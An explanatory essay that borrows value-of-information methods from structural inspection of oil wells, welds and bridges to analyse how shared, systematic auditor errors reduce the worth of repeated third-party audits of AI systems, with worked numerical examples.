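# The value of repeated AI audits when their errors are systematic and shared

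## What an audit is worth and how it can be wrong

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination by a body that neither built nor operates it. Auditors can repeat the examination every year or after every large change. Each repetition costs money, and its value depends partly on the kinds of errors auditors make. If the second auditor misses the same problems as the first, a second clean result adds little. Engineers who maintain bridges, oil wells and wind turbines have a similar problem with inspections, and they have a method for calculating what an inspection is worth before paying for it. Since about 2020, some of them have extended the calculation to account for instruments that are systematically off and errors that recur from one inspection to the next. Whether the extended calculation also works for repeated audits of deployed AI systems is an open question.

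The question is also practical, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes systems that evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them.

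### Inspecting structures and auditing AI systems

Structural integrity management is the planning of inspections, repairs and replacement so that a structure stays safe at acceptable cost. The ISO standard for fixed offshore platforms, *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (2019), describes it as a cycle that runs throughout the structure's service life. Operators gather data on the structure, evaluate whether it is still fit for service, choose a strategy for inspection and maintenance, and carry it out, which yields new data. Under risk-based inspection, they inspect more often and more closely where the risk is greater. According to Straub's *Value of Information Analysis with Structural Reliability Methods* (2013), civil engineers have considered putting a value on inspections since the early 1970s, and early applications concerned fatigue in aircraft and offshore structures. For most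 of that time, researchers allowed for imprecise instruments but generally assumed that inspection results were unbiased and independent. In *On information modeling in structural integrity management*, Ali, Qin and Faber (2022) set out to test what is lost by making that assumption.

AI auditing is much younger, and its vocabulary is less settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives evidence-based assurance about them. The auditor may verify a specific claim, such as how much computing power was used to train a model, or evaluate the system by measuring its properties. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the word more loosely, for any formalised evaluation of an AI model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*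 (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of whole AI systems and found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and over 66% were concepts or proposals.

The auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines. Many evaluations take place before release, on benchmarks or data that the developer has held back. Auditing a system in use is harder, partly because auditors must filter large amounts of usage data automatically. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) identifies this filtering as a further source of error. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the surrounding software and as users change their behaviour.

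### The value of information

The value of information is how much better the expected outcome is when someone decides with the audit result than when they decide without it:

value of information = expected outcome with the result − expected outcome without it

Konakli and Faber (2014), in *Value of Information Analysis in Structural Safety*, give the version that engineers use. Write θ for the true but unknown state of the structure, *a* for an action such as repairing it, *b*(*a*, θ) for the benefit of that action in that state, and *X* for the inspection result. Then

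VoI = E[ max over *a* of E( *b*(*a*, θ) | *X* ) ] − max over *a* of E[ *b*(*a*, θ) ]

where E stands for an average weighted by probability. To get the last term, the owner picks the one action that looks best on present knowledge. To get the term before it, the owner goes through every result the inspection might give, works out the best action after each, and averages the benefits. All of this can happen before anyone inspects anything. The difference is never negative, because an owner can always ignore a result, and the inspection is worth buying if the difference exceeds its price.

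If the same action is best after every possible result, the information is worth nothing. Konakli and Faber illustrate this with a component that has a 30-year service life, a failure cost of 1,000 and a replacement cost of 10. Without an inspection, the owner should replace the component if the decision falls between the 8th and the 24th year, and leave it otherwise. Even an inspection that reveals the component's exact strength has value only if it reverses that choice.

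*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that information can improve predictions without improving the decisions based on them. The paper also tests this on chest X-rays, pairing five radiologists with an image classifier on five conditions, for 25 combinations. On average, the radiologists' readings improved the classifier's predictions considerably. When all errors counted equally, the readings had some estimated value for decisions in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed disease, the estimated value fell to zero in 18 of them, although the readings were the same. The test involved human review of single predictions, but the proof covers any signal used to choose among a finite number of actions, including an audit result.

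Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reach the same conclusion for a firm that keeps evaluating an AI agent after release. If the firm has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluations don't change its expected losses, so the firm is worse off by the cost of the programme.

### One audit, worked through

Suppose an operator must decide whether to deploy an AI system that is faulty with probability 0.5. Deploying it causes a loss of 100 if it is faulty and no loss if it is sound. Withholding it causes a loss of 20 whether it is faulty or sound. Without an audit, the expected loss from deployment is 50, so the operator withholds the system. Deployment has the lower expected loss only when the probability of a fault is below 0.2.

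Now an auditor offers to examine the system. The auditor catches 70% of faulty systems and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, which gives these probabilities:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| System is faulty | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| System is sound | 0.475 | 0.025 |

A pass cuts the chance of a fault by about half, to 0.150 / 0.625 = 0.24, but the expected loss from deploying is still 24, against 20 for withholding. After a fail, the chance of a fault is 0.93. The operator withholds in both cases, so this audit is worth 0. A second audit could change that if its errors do not simply repeat those of the first.

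Perfect information would be worth 10, because an operator who knew whether the system had a fault would pay 20 in the half of cases where it did and nothing in the rest, for an average of 10 instead of 20. Straub treats the value of perfect information as the upper limit on what any inspection can be worth, so no audit of this system justifies a price above 10. Real inspections of structures fall short of this limit even with flawless instruments, because future loads remain uncertain. Similarly, an auditor cannot know what people will later do with an AI system.

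The audit's value of zero depends on the numbers in the example. If the auditor caught 90% of faulty systems, the operator would deploy after a pass and the audit would be worth 5.5. If the auditor still caught only 70% but withholding cost 30 instead of 20, the audit would be worth 3.75. The value also depends on whether the operator is free to choose what to do with the result. A decision rule is a fixed instruction that turns an audit result into an action, and "deploy after a pass" is an obvious one to put in a contract or regulation. Under that rule, the original audit leads to an expected cost of 22.5, which is 2.5 more than with no audit. Konakli and Faber's guarantee that an audit's value is never negative applies to an operator who knows the auditor's error rates and acts on them, and few operators of AI systems are in that position.

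Some people who design AI evaluations have called for this kind of reasoning, though without the arithmetic. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to specify which decision depends on an evaluation before they build it. They consider both the harm of missing a danger and the harm of imposing needless restrictions when the test is too strict. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) explicitly includes the value of information, but acknowledges that it is hard to estimate because it depends on what the development team does next.

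### Probability of detection

The 70% in the example is a probability of detection, the chance that an inspection finds a fault of a given size or kind when it is present. For structures it is normally a curve, because inspectors find large cracks more reliably than small ones. Engineers estimate the curve by testing the method on samples with damage of known size and recording either a hit or a miss or the strength of the signal, as *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) explains. A signal counts as a hit when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the probability of detection and the false-alarm rate, so two methods are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, as *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) states. An AI auditor who advertises a high detection rate without giving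 a false-alarm rate has therefore provided an incomplete measure of performance.

Some AI faults can be measured by frequency, much as physical flaws are measured by size. A test of 1,000 independent conversations will almost certainly include a failure if the system misbehaves in one conversation in a hundred, but has only about a 10% chance of including one if it misbehaves in one in ten thousand. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates a limit on how far a single result of this sort can move a reasonable person's belief. Kaur compared eight suites of red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with that limit and found current benchmarks adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

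### Random error and bias

Random error varies unpredictably between measurements and averages out over many. Bias, or systematic error, pushes measurements in one direction, and taking more measurements does not remove it. Suppose a gauge for crack depth has random errors of typically 4 mm and an unknown bias of typically 3 mm. A single reading is then off by about 5 mm (the square root of 4² + 3²). The average of a hundred readings is still off by about 3 mm, because averaging shrinks only the random part. Similarly, if an AI auditor uses an automatic grader that accepts one wrong answer in ten, the reported score will still be too high after the auditor goes from a thousand test questions to a million.

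A bias does little harm once someone knows its size, because they can subtract it. Zhang and Esposito did this with 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. Reviewers watched the recordings and scored them on things like delays, interruptions and sound quality. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, a large gap. When the stricter one joined in May, the raw scores levelled off as though the agent had stopped improving. After Zhang and Esposito subtracted the difference between reviewers, they found that the agent's measured reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

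The overlapping batches, though, show only the difference between the reviewers. If both were too lenient by the same amount, comparing their scores would not show it. The trend would still be correct, since a constant leniency cancels out from one batch to the next, but a verdict on whether the agent was good enough to use would be wrong. To find a bias that all the auditors share, someone needs a system whose true condition they know by other means.

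### Why successive results agree

Two audits of a system can give the same result because both are right or because both make the same error. Ali and colleagues identify two separate sources of dependence between inspection results. Both inspections observe the same structure, and both may contain the same measurement error. Agreement between them may therefore be evidence about the instrument rather than the structure.

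Two auditors can agree because they make the same errors or because they both detect the true state of the system, and raw agreement doesn't separate the two. If two auditors like the one in the example make independent errors, their results still have a correlation of about 0.45, because faulty systems tend to fail both audits and sound ones tend to pass both. Error correlation, written ρ, is the correlation that remains when the true state of the system is held fixed. Among faulty systems, for example, it measures whether a miss by one auditor makes a miss by the other more likely. Estimating ρ from audit reports requires knowing, or assuming something about, which systems were faulty.

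A bias can be persistent, meaning it stays the same over time, or fresh, meaning it can differ at each inspection. Ali and colleagues' example of a persistent bias is a strain gauge installed at the wrong angle, which is off by the same amount at every reading. Their example of a fresh bias is a device that an inspector calibrates once, on one weld, and then uses on welds of different shapes. An AI auditor who reuses a flawed set of test questions every year resembles the badly mounted gauge. Replacing the questions each year may turn the persistent bias into a fresh one, if the new questions do not have the old flaw.

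Auditors who work independently can still make the same errors. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program were written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Later theorists attributed such results to some inputs being hard for everyone. An AI auditor may also come from the same model family as the system it audits, and so have the same weaknesses.

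### The nearest studies of AI systems

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have applied the structural method, which allows for biased and dependent inspections, to third-party audits of AI systems. Zhang and Esposito come closest. In their model, a deployed agent's reliability drifts, raters have individual biases, and the value of each round of evaluation depends on the repairs it leads to. They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, uncertainty about the agent grows as large as the biggest change they saw from a software update, though they call the figure imprecise. But the firm runs the evaluations itself, and Zhang and Esposito did not estimate the value of evaluation from their data.

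Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor, a reliability engineering term for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, to an AI auditor and the system it audits. They assume that an auditor from the same model family as the system shares 90% of its misses with that system, and that an internal human team reports what it finds with probability 0.6. From these assumptions, rather than from observed audits, they calculate that a conventional internal audit reveals 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Their model also gives the probability that several auditors all miss the same fault. Calculating what the audits are worth from that probability would require the costs and the choice of action that the structural engineers start from.

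## How shared errors reduce the value of repeated audits

Suppose several auditors score the same AI system, and the system does not change between audits. Each score they report has three parts:

reported score = true score + shared bias + random error

Nobody knows the actual size of the bias, so write β for how large it typically is and σ for how large the random error typically is (both are standard deviations). Averaging *n* reports shrinks only the random part:

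variance of the error in the average = β² + σ²/*n*

As *n* grows, only β² is left.

The same two numbers give the error correlation. Two reports have only the bias in common, so ρ is the bias's share of the total error variance, β²/(β² + σ²). Substituting this into the formula above gives the effective number of audits, the number of independent audits that would be as precise as the *n* correlated ones:

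effective number of audits = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of audits equals the actual number when ρ is 0 and is one when ρ is 1, however many audits are run. For values in between, it never exceeds 1/ρ.

If the bias is typically 6 points and the random error is typically 8 points, a single audit is off by about 10 points (the square root of 36 + 64), and ρ is 36/100 = 0.36.

| Audits | Typical error of the average | Typical error if all errors were independent | Effective number |
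|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 2.73 |
| No limit | 6.0 | 0 | 2.78 |

Five audits count as about two independent ones, and increasing the number from five to a hundred reduces error by less than one point. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many reports. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, applies the same formula to repeated trials. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, either 100 or 1,000 trials are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

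The formula assumes that every pair of audits is equally correlated. If each audit firm has its own bias, the value of repeated audits also depends on how the operator divides them among firms. With the numbers above, six audits by one firm count as 2.1 independent audits. Three audits by each of two firms with unrelated biases count as 3.5, and one audit by each of six such firms counts as 6.

A less accurate auditor can be the better choice for a second audit if its errors are unrelated to the first auditor's. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a result by Hogarth that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation is more valuable than adding the most accurate individuals. In the example, a second audit by the same auditor leaves the average of the two audits off by 8.2 points. Using a different auditor, whose errors are typically 12 points but unrelated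 to the first auditor's, reduces that to 7.8 points.

### Research on dependent sources

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled a decision maker who receives estimates from several sources whose errors follow a joint distribution, focusing on the case where that distribution is normal. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low".

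Clemen and Winkler also found that when sources are dependent, the value of each further source can fall quickly, and the value of an unlimited number of sources can stay well below that of perfect information. In the table, an operator is still uncertain by about 6 points however many audits it has, so it will sometimes make the wrong choice if its system scores close to the pass mark. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

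*On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds the same pattern among professional forecasters, with sharply diminishing gains from averaging more of their predictions. It uses the average spread of the forecasters' errors and the average dependence between those errors to derive how quickly the gains shrink.

Published correlations between human experts are often high, but not all of them estimate ρ, the correlation between errors. Broomell and Budescu cite an average of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast the advertising pages of *Time* magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures are correlations between opinions, so putting 0.8 into the formula and concluding that no panel is worth more than 1.25 experts would overstate the problem.

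Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested this effect on reports by AI agents, using cases with known answers. A small language model read memos about 300 fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from three figures. Bara combined up to 32 reports on a single memo and calculated a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With one report, it did so 94% of the time. Treating 32 reports as independent made the range far too narrow, and it contained the true value only 26% of the time. When the calculation allowed for the shared memo, the range contained the true value 85% to 94% of the time. The two methods performed equally well when 16 reports came from 16 separate memos.

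Repeated readings of the same memo shared two sources of error. Each memo differed from the truth by some amount, and the model made mistakes in reading it. Bara found a correlation of about 0.72 between the model's mistakes on repeated readings of the same memo. Combining both sources with Bara's formula gives a total ρ of about 0.81, so any number of readings of one memo is worth at most about 1.2 independent readings. An auditor who runs the same AI grader many times over the same transcripts may face a similar limit.

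### Detecting change

A persistent bias is harmful when the operator wants to know how good a system is, but helpful when the operator wants to know whether it has changed. Subtracting one audit from the next removes any bias that both contain:

second score − first score = true change + difference between the random errors

If each audit's random error is typically 8 points, the difference between two audits is typically off by about 11.3 points (the square root of 64 + 64). If each audit also had its own independent bias, the biases would not cancel, and the difference would typically be off by about 14.1 points (the square root of 100 + 100).

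| | Persistent bias | Fresh biases |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the average of two audits | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Typical error in the difference between them | 11.3 | 14.1 |

If each audit's error has variance *v* and the errors of two audits have correlation ρ, the error in their average has variance *v*(1 + ρ)/2 and the error in their difference has variance 2*v*(1 − ρ). A higher ρ therefore makes the average less precise and the difference more precise.

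Pipeline operators use this property when they measure corrosion. They send inspection tools through a pipe to measure how much metal it has lost, then compare successive runs to see how fast it is corroding. Plummer and Race, in *Determining pipeline corrosion growth rates*, describe software that compares the raw data from two runs so that analysts can identify and remove differences caused by the tools or the methods of analysis. Some uncertainty remains, which *Assessing Repeat ILI Data Using Signal-to-Signal Comparison Techniques* attributes to matching the corroded spots in the two sets of data and to the tools' bias and repeatability errors.

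An operator who wants to know whether an update made an AI system worse should keep the test questions and the grader the same. A new auditor with different methods is more useful for deciding whether the system is good enough to deploy. One audit programme may need both kinds of audit.

The bias cancels only if it is constant. If the company that supplies the grader updates it between audits, or if the new version of the system writes in a style that the grader favours, the bias shifts, and the shift looks like a change in the system. For example, the scores of Zhang and Esposito's interview agent levelled off when a stricter reviewer joined.

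### A second audit in the worked example

The effective number of audits applies to averaged scores. For pass-or-fail audits, the value of repeating them depends on how often the auditors miss the same fault.

The single audit in the earlier example was worth 0. A pass left a 0.24 chance of a fault, and the operator needed less than 0.2 before deploying. Suppose the operator now buys a second audit with the same error rates and deploys only after two passes. Each auditor misses 30% of faulty systems and passes 95% of sound ones. If the error correlation is ρ for both kinds of system, then:

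chance that both pass a faulty system = 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7 × ρ = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

chance that both pass a sound system = 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05 × ρ = 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ

Half of all systems are faulty, and deploying a faulty one costs 100, so faulty deployments add 4.5 + 10.5ρ to the expected loss. The operator withholds the system in every other case where the two passes do not occur, at a cost of 20, which adds 10.075 − 2.575ρ. The total is 14.575 + 7.925ρ. Without audits the operator withholds the system and loses 20, so the pair is worth

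20 − (14.575 + 7.925ρ) = 5.425 − 7.925ρ

| ρ | Chance of a fault after two passes | Value of deploying after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 5.4 |
| 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | −2.5 |

With independent errors, two audits are worth 5.4 together, more than half the value of perfect information, even though each is worth nothing alone. A third independent audit, with deployment only after three passes, would raise the total to 7.5. The value of successive audits therefore does not always decline from the start, because the first may be worthless without a second.

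Almost all the damage from correlation comes from shared misses. If the correlation were 1 among faulty systems and 0 among sound ones, the pair would lose 8.4 of its value. Shared false alarms increase the pair's value, by at most about 0.5, because an operator who requires two passes rejects fewer sound systems when both auditors raise false alarms about the same ones. An estimate of ρ that comes mainly from sound systems would therefore be of little use for judging the risk of shared misses.

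An operator who knows that ρ is above 0.68 will withhold the system whatever the auditors report, so the pair of audits is worth 0. An operator who assumes the errors are independent will put the chance of a fault after two passes at 0.09 and deploy. If the two auditors make exactly the same errors, the chance is actually 0.24, and the operator is on average 2.5 worse off than with no audits.

When ρ is below 0.68, assuming independence does not change the decision to deploy, but it makes the audits look more valuable than they are. At a ρ of 0.36, an operator who assumes independence would value a pair of audits at 5.4, when the pair is worth 2.6.

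### When nobody knows the correlation

Two matching reports are stronger evidence when their errors are independent, as Bara shows with a simple case. Two answers are equally likely at the start, each report is right 70% of the time, and the reports agree. The chance that they are right is about 84.5% if their errors are independent, but still 70% if one report is a copy of the other. Someone who sees only the reports must give the same estimate in both situations, and will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

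Checking whether audit reports look alike does not help much in working out how many separate sources lie behind them. Bara tested a method that estimates this number by grouping reports with similar text. Changing how the information was presented shifted the estimate by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by 0.04. An operator would learn more by asking what data, test questions and AI models each auditor used, though even a complete answer could miss a common cause that nobody had recorded.

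Statisticians need enough past results to estimate error correlations. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* discusses why simple methods that assume independence often do well with few past forecasts. Estimating the correlations adds errors that can outweigh the benefit. However, assuming independence is a serious problem in the audit example when ρ is high. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, likewise finds that the combined estimate is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

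De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, studied a related problem in which the available choices have correlated outcomes. They found that different assumptions about correlation can lead to contradictory conclusions about the value of information, and recommended that analysts state their assumptions.

Another approach is to calculate a range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) considers decisions where the evidence fits many probability distributions, for example because the dependence between quantities is poorly known. It calculates the value of information under each distribution and reports the lowest and highest values. Suppose the operator in the example knows only that ρ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The pair of audits is then worth between 1.5 and 3.8, so it is worth buying at a price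 of 1. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the value ranges from 0 to 3.8, and the operator cannot justify even a low price without learning more about the auditors.

### When information has negative value

Free information cannot hurt a decision maker who understands it and may ignore it. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020), in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, explain this by counting plans. Two audits that each end in a pass or a fail have four possible combined results. The operator can deploy or withhold after each combined result, which makes 16 plans. Without the audits, the operator can only choose between always deploying and always withholding. The 16 plans include these two, so the best of the 16 is at least as good as the better of the two.

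This holds on average, before the results are known, but any single result can still be misleading. With two independent audits, the operator in the example has a 4.5% chance of deploying a faulty system because both audits passed it, a mistake the operator would never make without the audits.

Pozzi and colleagues note that someone who trusts a sensor too much, or does not know that it is biased, may do better without it. The loss of 2.5 from two auditors with identical errors is an example. Pozzi and colleagues recommend that anyone who doubts a model extend it to cover all of their uncertainty. For audits, that would mean treating ρ as unknown instead of setting it to zero.

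If each audit in the example costs 2, the pair costs 4 and is worth buying only when the correlation ρ is below 0.18. A moderate correlation can make a second audit a bad purchase even when the results are still useful.

Pozzi and colleagues analyse regulations that require a manager to repair a structure when its probability of failure exceeds a set limit. If the manager would have accepted a higher risk, an inspection may trigger a repair that the manager considers unnecessary. The manager can then rationally refuse a free inspection, or even pay to avoid one.

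The same can happen with an AI system. Suppose it has an 8% chance of a fault, and a regulation requires the operator to withhold it if that chance exceeds 10%. With the same losses as before, the operator would prefer to deploy as long as the chance of a fault is no more than 20%. A weak auditor catches 30% of faulty systems and wrongly fails 20% of sound ones, so a fail raises the chance of a fault to 11.5%. Without the regulation, the operator would deploy whatever the result, and the audit would be worth 0. Under the regulation, the operator has to withhold the system after a fail, and the audit raises the expected loss from 8 to 9.76. The operator would pay up to 1.76 to avoid it.

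If a faulty system does 200 of harm in total, half of it to people other than the operator, the regulation's 10% limit is exactly right for society as a whole. The audit then reduces society's expected loss from 16 to 15.36, so its value is 0.64. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that regulators use penalties and incentives to align the manager's losses with society's, since the manager would then want the same inspections as society.

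Such rules can also make information look too valuable. A manager whose structure is just over the limit may pay a lot for barely relevant data, because even a slight improvement in the estimate removes the obligation to repair. An AI company just short of a required standard would have a similar reason to buy one more audit.

The law can also discourage people from finding out about risks. Pozzi and colleagues point out that courts typically punish recklessness, where someone knew of a danger, more severely than negligence, where they should have known. They also cite an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, which reduced the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success.

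*Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring* (Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) describes an owner who decides whether to pay for sensors on a bridge and a manager who decides what to do with the readings. Both have the same beliefs about the bridge and interpret the data the same way. They differ only in how much risk they will accept.

The example is the Streicker Bridge, a footbridge at Princeton University that has fibre-optic sensors. A truck has hit the bridge, and the fictional manager can leave it open or close it for a month. Closing it costs $139,800. Leaving it open costs nothing if the bridge is undamaged and $881,600 if it is damaged. The owner weighs these losses at face value, while the manager gives less weight to very large ones.

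If the chance of damage is 65%, the owner and the manager would both close the bridge without any data. With a strain reading, the owner would leave it open only if the reading were below −84 microstrain (millionths of relative stretching), but the manager would leave it open at anything below 247. For readings in between, the manager would leave the bridge open when the owner would rather close it. Verzobio and colleagues calculate that the sensor is therefore worth −$11,610 to the owner, who would pay up to that much to stop the manager from using it. Repeating the calculation with their published inputs gives the same figure and shows that the sensor would be worth about $2,000 to the owner if the owner made the decision.

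With these two attitudes to risk, the value is negative when the chance of damage is between 58% and 87%. Verzobio and colleagues conclude that it can be negative only if the manager accepts more risk than the owner, but they derive this for cases where both would close the bridge without data. When both would leave it open, a manager who is more cautious than the owner can also make the value negative by closing the bridge too readily. The regulation in the AI example has this effect because the operator would deploy without an audit and the rule is more cautious than the operator.

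Parties who each maintain part of a system can also have conflicting interests. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) considers two agents who each maintain one component of a system that works only if both components do. Inspecting a component can leave one agent worse off, because the result changes what each agent chooses to repair. A subsidy for repairs can steer the agents away from poor outcomes and ensure that inspection leaves neither worse off.

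Verzobio and colleagues suggest that an owner could set a strict standard for the manager's decisions, so that the manager acts as the owner would. An AI company's customers or regulators could similarly specify in advance what the company must do after each audit result. But if the company also decides whether to order the audit, a strict standard may give it a reason not to order one, as with the manager who refuses a free inspection.

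## Inspections of an oil well and a welded joint

Ali and colleagues calculated how bias and dependence change the value of inspections for two structures, an oil well that slowly clogs and a steel weld that slowly cracks. Both examples are computer simulations that assume the prices and the sizes of the errors. They show what would follow if inspectors made errors of a certain kind, but they don't measure how large real inspectors' errors are.

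### Five classes of information

The study takes its classification of information from *Faith and fakes* (Nielsen, Glavind and colleagues, 2019), a paper about making decisions when some of the information may be wrong or deliberately false.

| Class | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant and precise | A welded joint has survived 20 years of loading |
| 2 | Relevant but imprecise | The measured size of a crack is slightly off |
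| 3 | Irrelevant | An inspector mistakes slag left over from welding for a crack |
| 4 | Relevant but incorrect | An inspector reports a crack that does not exist, or misses one that does |
| 5 | Disrupted or delayed | A technical failure or a cyberattack holds up the data |

Incorrect information can come from gross errors, such as using defective equipment or misreading a table, or from deliberate manipulation. Nielsen and colleagues argue that a decision maker should handle both with the same probability calculations. With manipulation, the decision maker may also be able to act against the source. They class small biases from poor calibration as frequent, individually minor hazards, which people tend to overlook even though the cumulative damage can be devastating.

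Ali and colleagues study only imprecise and incorrect information. They assume that every inspection is relevant and that its results arrive on time.

### Persistent and fresh bias

In Ali and colleagues' Model 1, the bias persists across inspections, like that of the badly mounted strain gauge, while in Model 2 each inspection has a new, independent bias. Ali and colleagues describe the models as the two extremes of dependence and suggest that statistical tests on real data could show which fits better.

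Their example of fresh bias is the device that an inspector calibrates on one weld and uses on others, but their calculations concern repeated inspections of the same structure. If an inspector returns to the same weld with the same device, the mismatch in shape is the same as last time, and so is the error. The device's bias is therefore fresh from weld to weld but persistent from year to year. The errors from an AI auditor's test questions could likewise differ between two companies' systems but recur every time the auditor tests either one.

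### The oil well

Mineral salts build up as scale inside the pipe that carries oil out of a well. In the simulation, the pipe has a radius of 40 mm, and the scale grows by 1.96 mm a year on average. A clean pipe delivers 1,000 barrels a day, which sell for 65 each, and output falls in proportion to the thickness of the scale. An inspection costs 10,000 and a cleaning costs 100,000. The well operates for 30 years, and the simulation discounts future income and costs at 5% a year.

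The operator inspects the pipe every 2, 6 or 10 years and cleans it if the measured scale exceeds a fixed limit of 10, 15 or 20 mm. The readings are typically off by 0, 2, 6 or 10 mm, and are equally likely to be too high or too low. The direction of the error either stays the same for all 30 years (persistent bias) or may change at each inspection (fresh bias). Ali and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations to compare these combinations.

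Each reading also has a random error with a standard deviation of one fifth of the bias. When the bias is zero, the random error is zero too, so the "unbiased" inspections are perfect. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of bias and random error.

Unbiased readings were generally worth the most, readings with fresh bias less, and readings with persistent bias the least. Bias made little difference when it was only 2 mm, when inspections were far apart, or when the operator let a thick layer build up before cleaning. In some cases biased readings were worth more than unbiased ones, which Ali and colleagues attribute to the low cost of cleaning compared with lost oil. A reading that is too high makes the operator clean early, which can save money.

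Ali and colleagues report that the value could fall close to zero or below it with a 10 mm bias, frequent inspections and "strict" criteria for cleaning, because the operator would often clean unnecessarily. They define strict criteria as a high limit, which is inconsistent with their statement elsewhere that a high limit makes bias negligible. Their explanation fits a low limit better. If the limit is 10 mm and the gauge reads 10 mm too high, the operator will clean a pipe that has almost no scale.

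### Checking the well results

We can roughly check these results from the published inputs if we assume that the scale grows by exactly 1.96 mm every year, that the readings have a bias but no random error, and that a completely blocked pipe produces nothing. The table shows how many millions more the well would then earn than one that is never cleaned, after discounting and subtracting the cost of inspections and cleaning.

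| | Inspected every 2 years, limit 10 mm, bias 10 mm | Inspected every 6 years, limit 15 mm, bias 6 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact readings | 138 | 97 |
| Persistent bias | 134 | 117 |
| Fresh bias | 145 | 111 |
| No inspections, cleaned at the same intervals | 171 | 138 |

With inspections every two years, exact readings first exceed 10 mm in year 6, so the operator cleans every six years. If the gauge always reads 10 mm too high, the operator cleans at every inspection, and the well gains 171 million. If it always reads 10 mm too low, the operator waits 12 years before each cleaning, and the gain is only 97 million. Under persistent bias these two cases are equally likely, so the average gain is 134 million.

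Under fresh bias, about half of the inspections give a high reading and lead to a cleaning. If one reading is too low, the next may be too high, so the pipe seldom goes many years without cleaning. The average time between cleanings is about four years, which is better for this well than the six years that exact readings would give.

With inspections every six years and a limit of 15 mm, bias can help and never hurts. An operator with exact readings finds 11.8 mm of scale in year 6, leaves it, and cleans in year 12. A gauge that reads 6 mm too high moves the cleaning up to year 6. A gauge that reads 6 mm too low doesn't change the schedule, because its reading in year 12 is 17.5 mm, still above the limit. Persistent bias is also slightly better than fresh bias here, though it is usually worse.

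The difference between 134 and 138 million is too small to support a strong conclusion. After ten years the scale is 19.6 mm thick, just short of the 20 mm at which the low-reading gauge triggers a cleaning. If growth varied from year to year, some pipes would reach 20 mm in time for a cleaning in year 10, and most of the difference would disappear.

None of these values is close to zero. At average growth, the worst outcome across all the combinations in the study is first cleaning the pipe in year 20, which still earns about 52 million more than never cleaning. Inspecting and cleaning every two years for 30 years costs less than 1 million after discounting, so unnecessary cleaning cannot explain a value near or below zero with the inputs that Ali and colleagues list. Either their simulation used other inputs or the low values have another cause.

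The last row of the table points to a larger problem, which is that the values in the study come almost entirely from cleaning the pipe rather than inspecting it. Ali and colleagues compare each inspection plan with never cleaning, which would leave the pipe completely blocked in year 21. Konakli and Faber define the value of information by comparison with the best that the operator could do without inspections. Each millimetre of scale costs about 593,000 a year in lost oil, so a cleaning pays for itself within a year once the scale is thicker than 0.17 mm. The operator should therefore clean at every opportunity, whatever the gauge shows, so the inspections in this example are worth nothing by Konakli and Faber's definition.

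This makes the well weaker evidence of how much harm errors do. When the readings should not affect the decision, an error does harm only if it delays a cleaning, and it helps if it brings one forward. A fairer test would set the price of cleaning high enough that the operator would sometimes want to wait.

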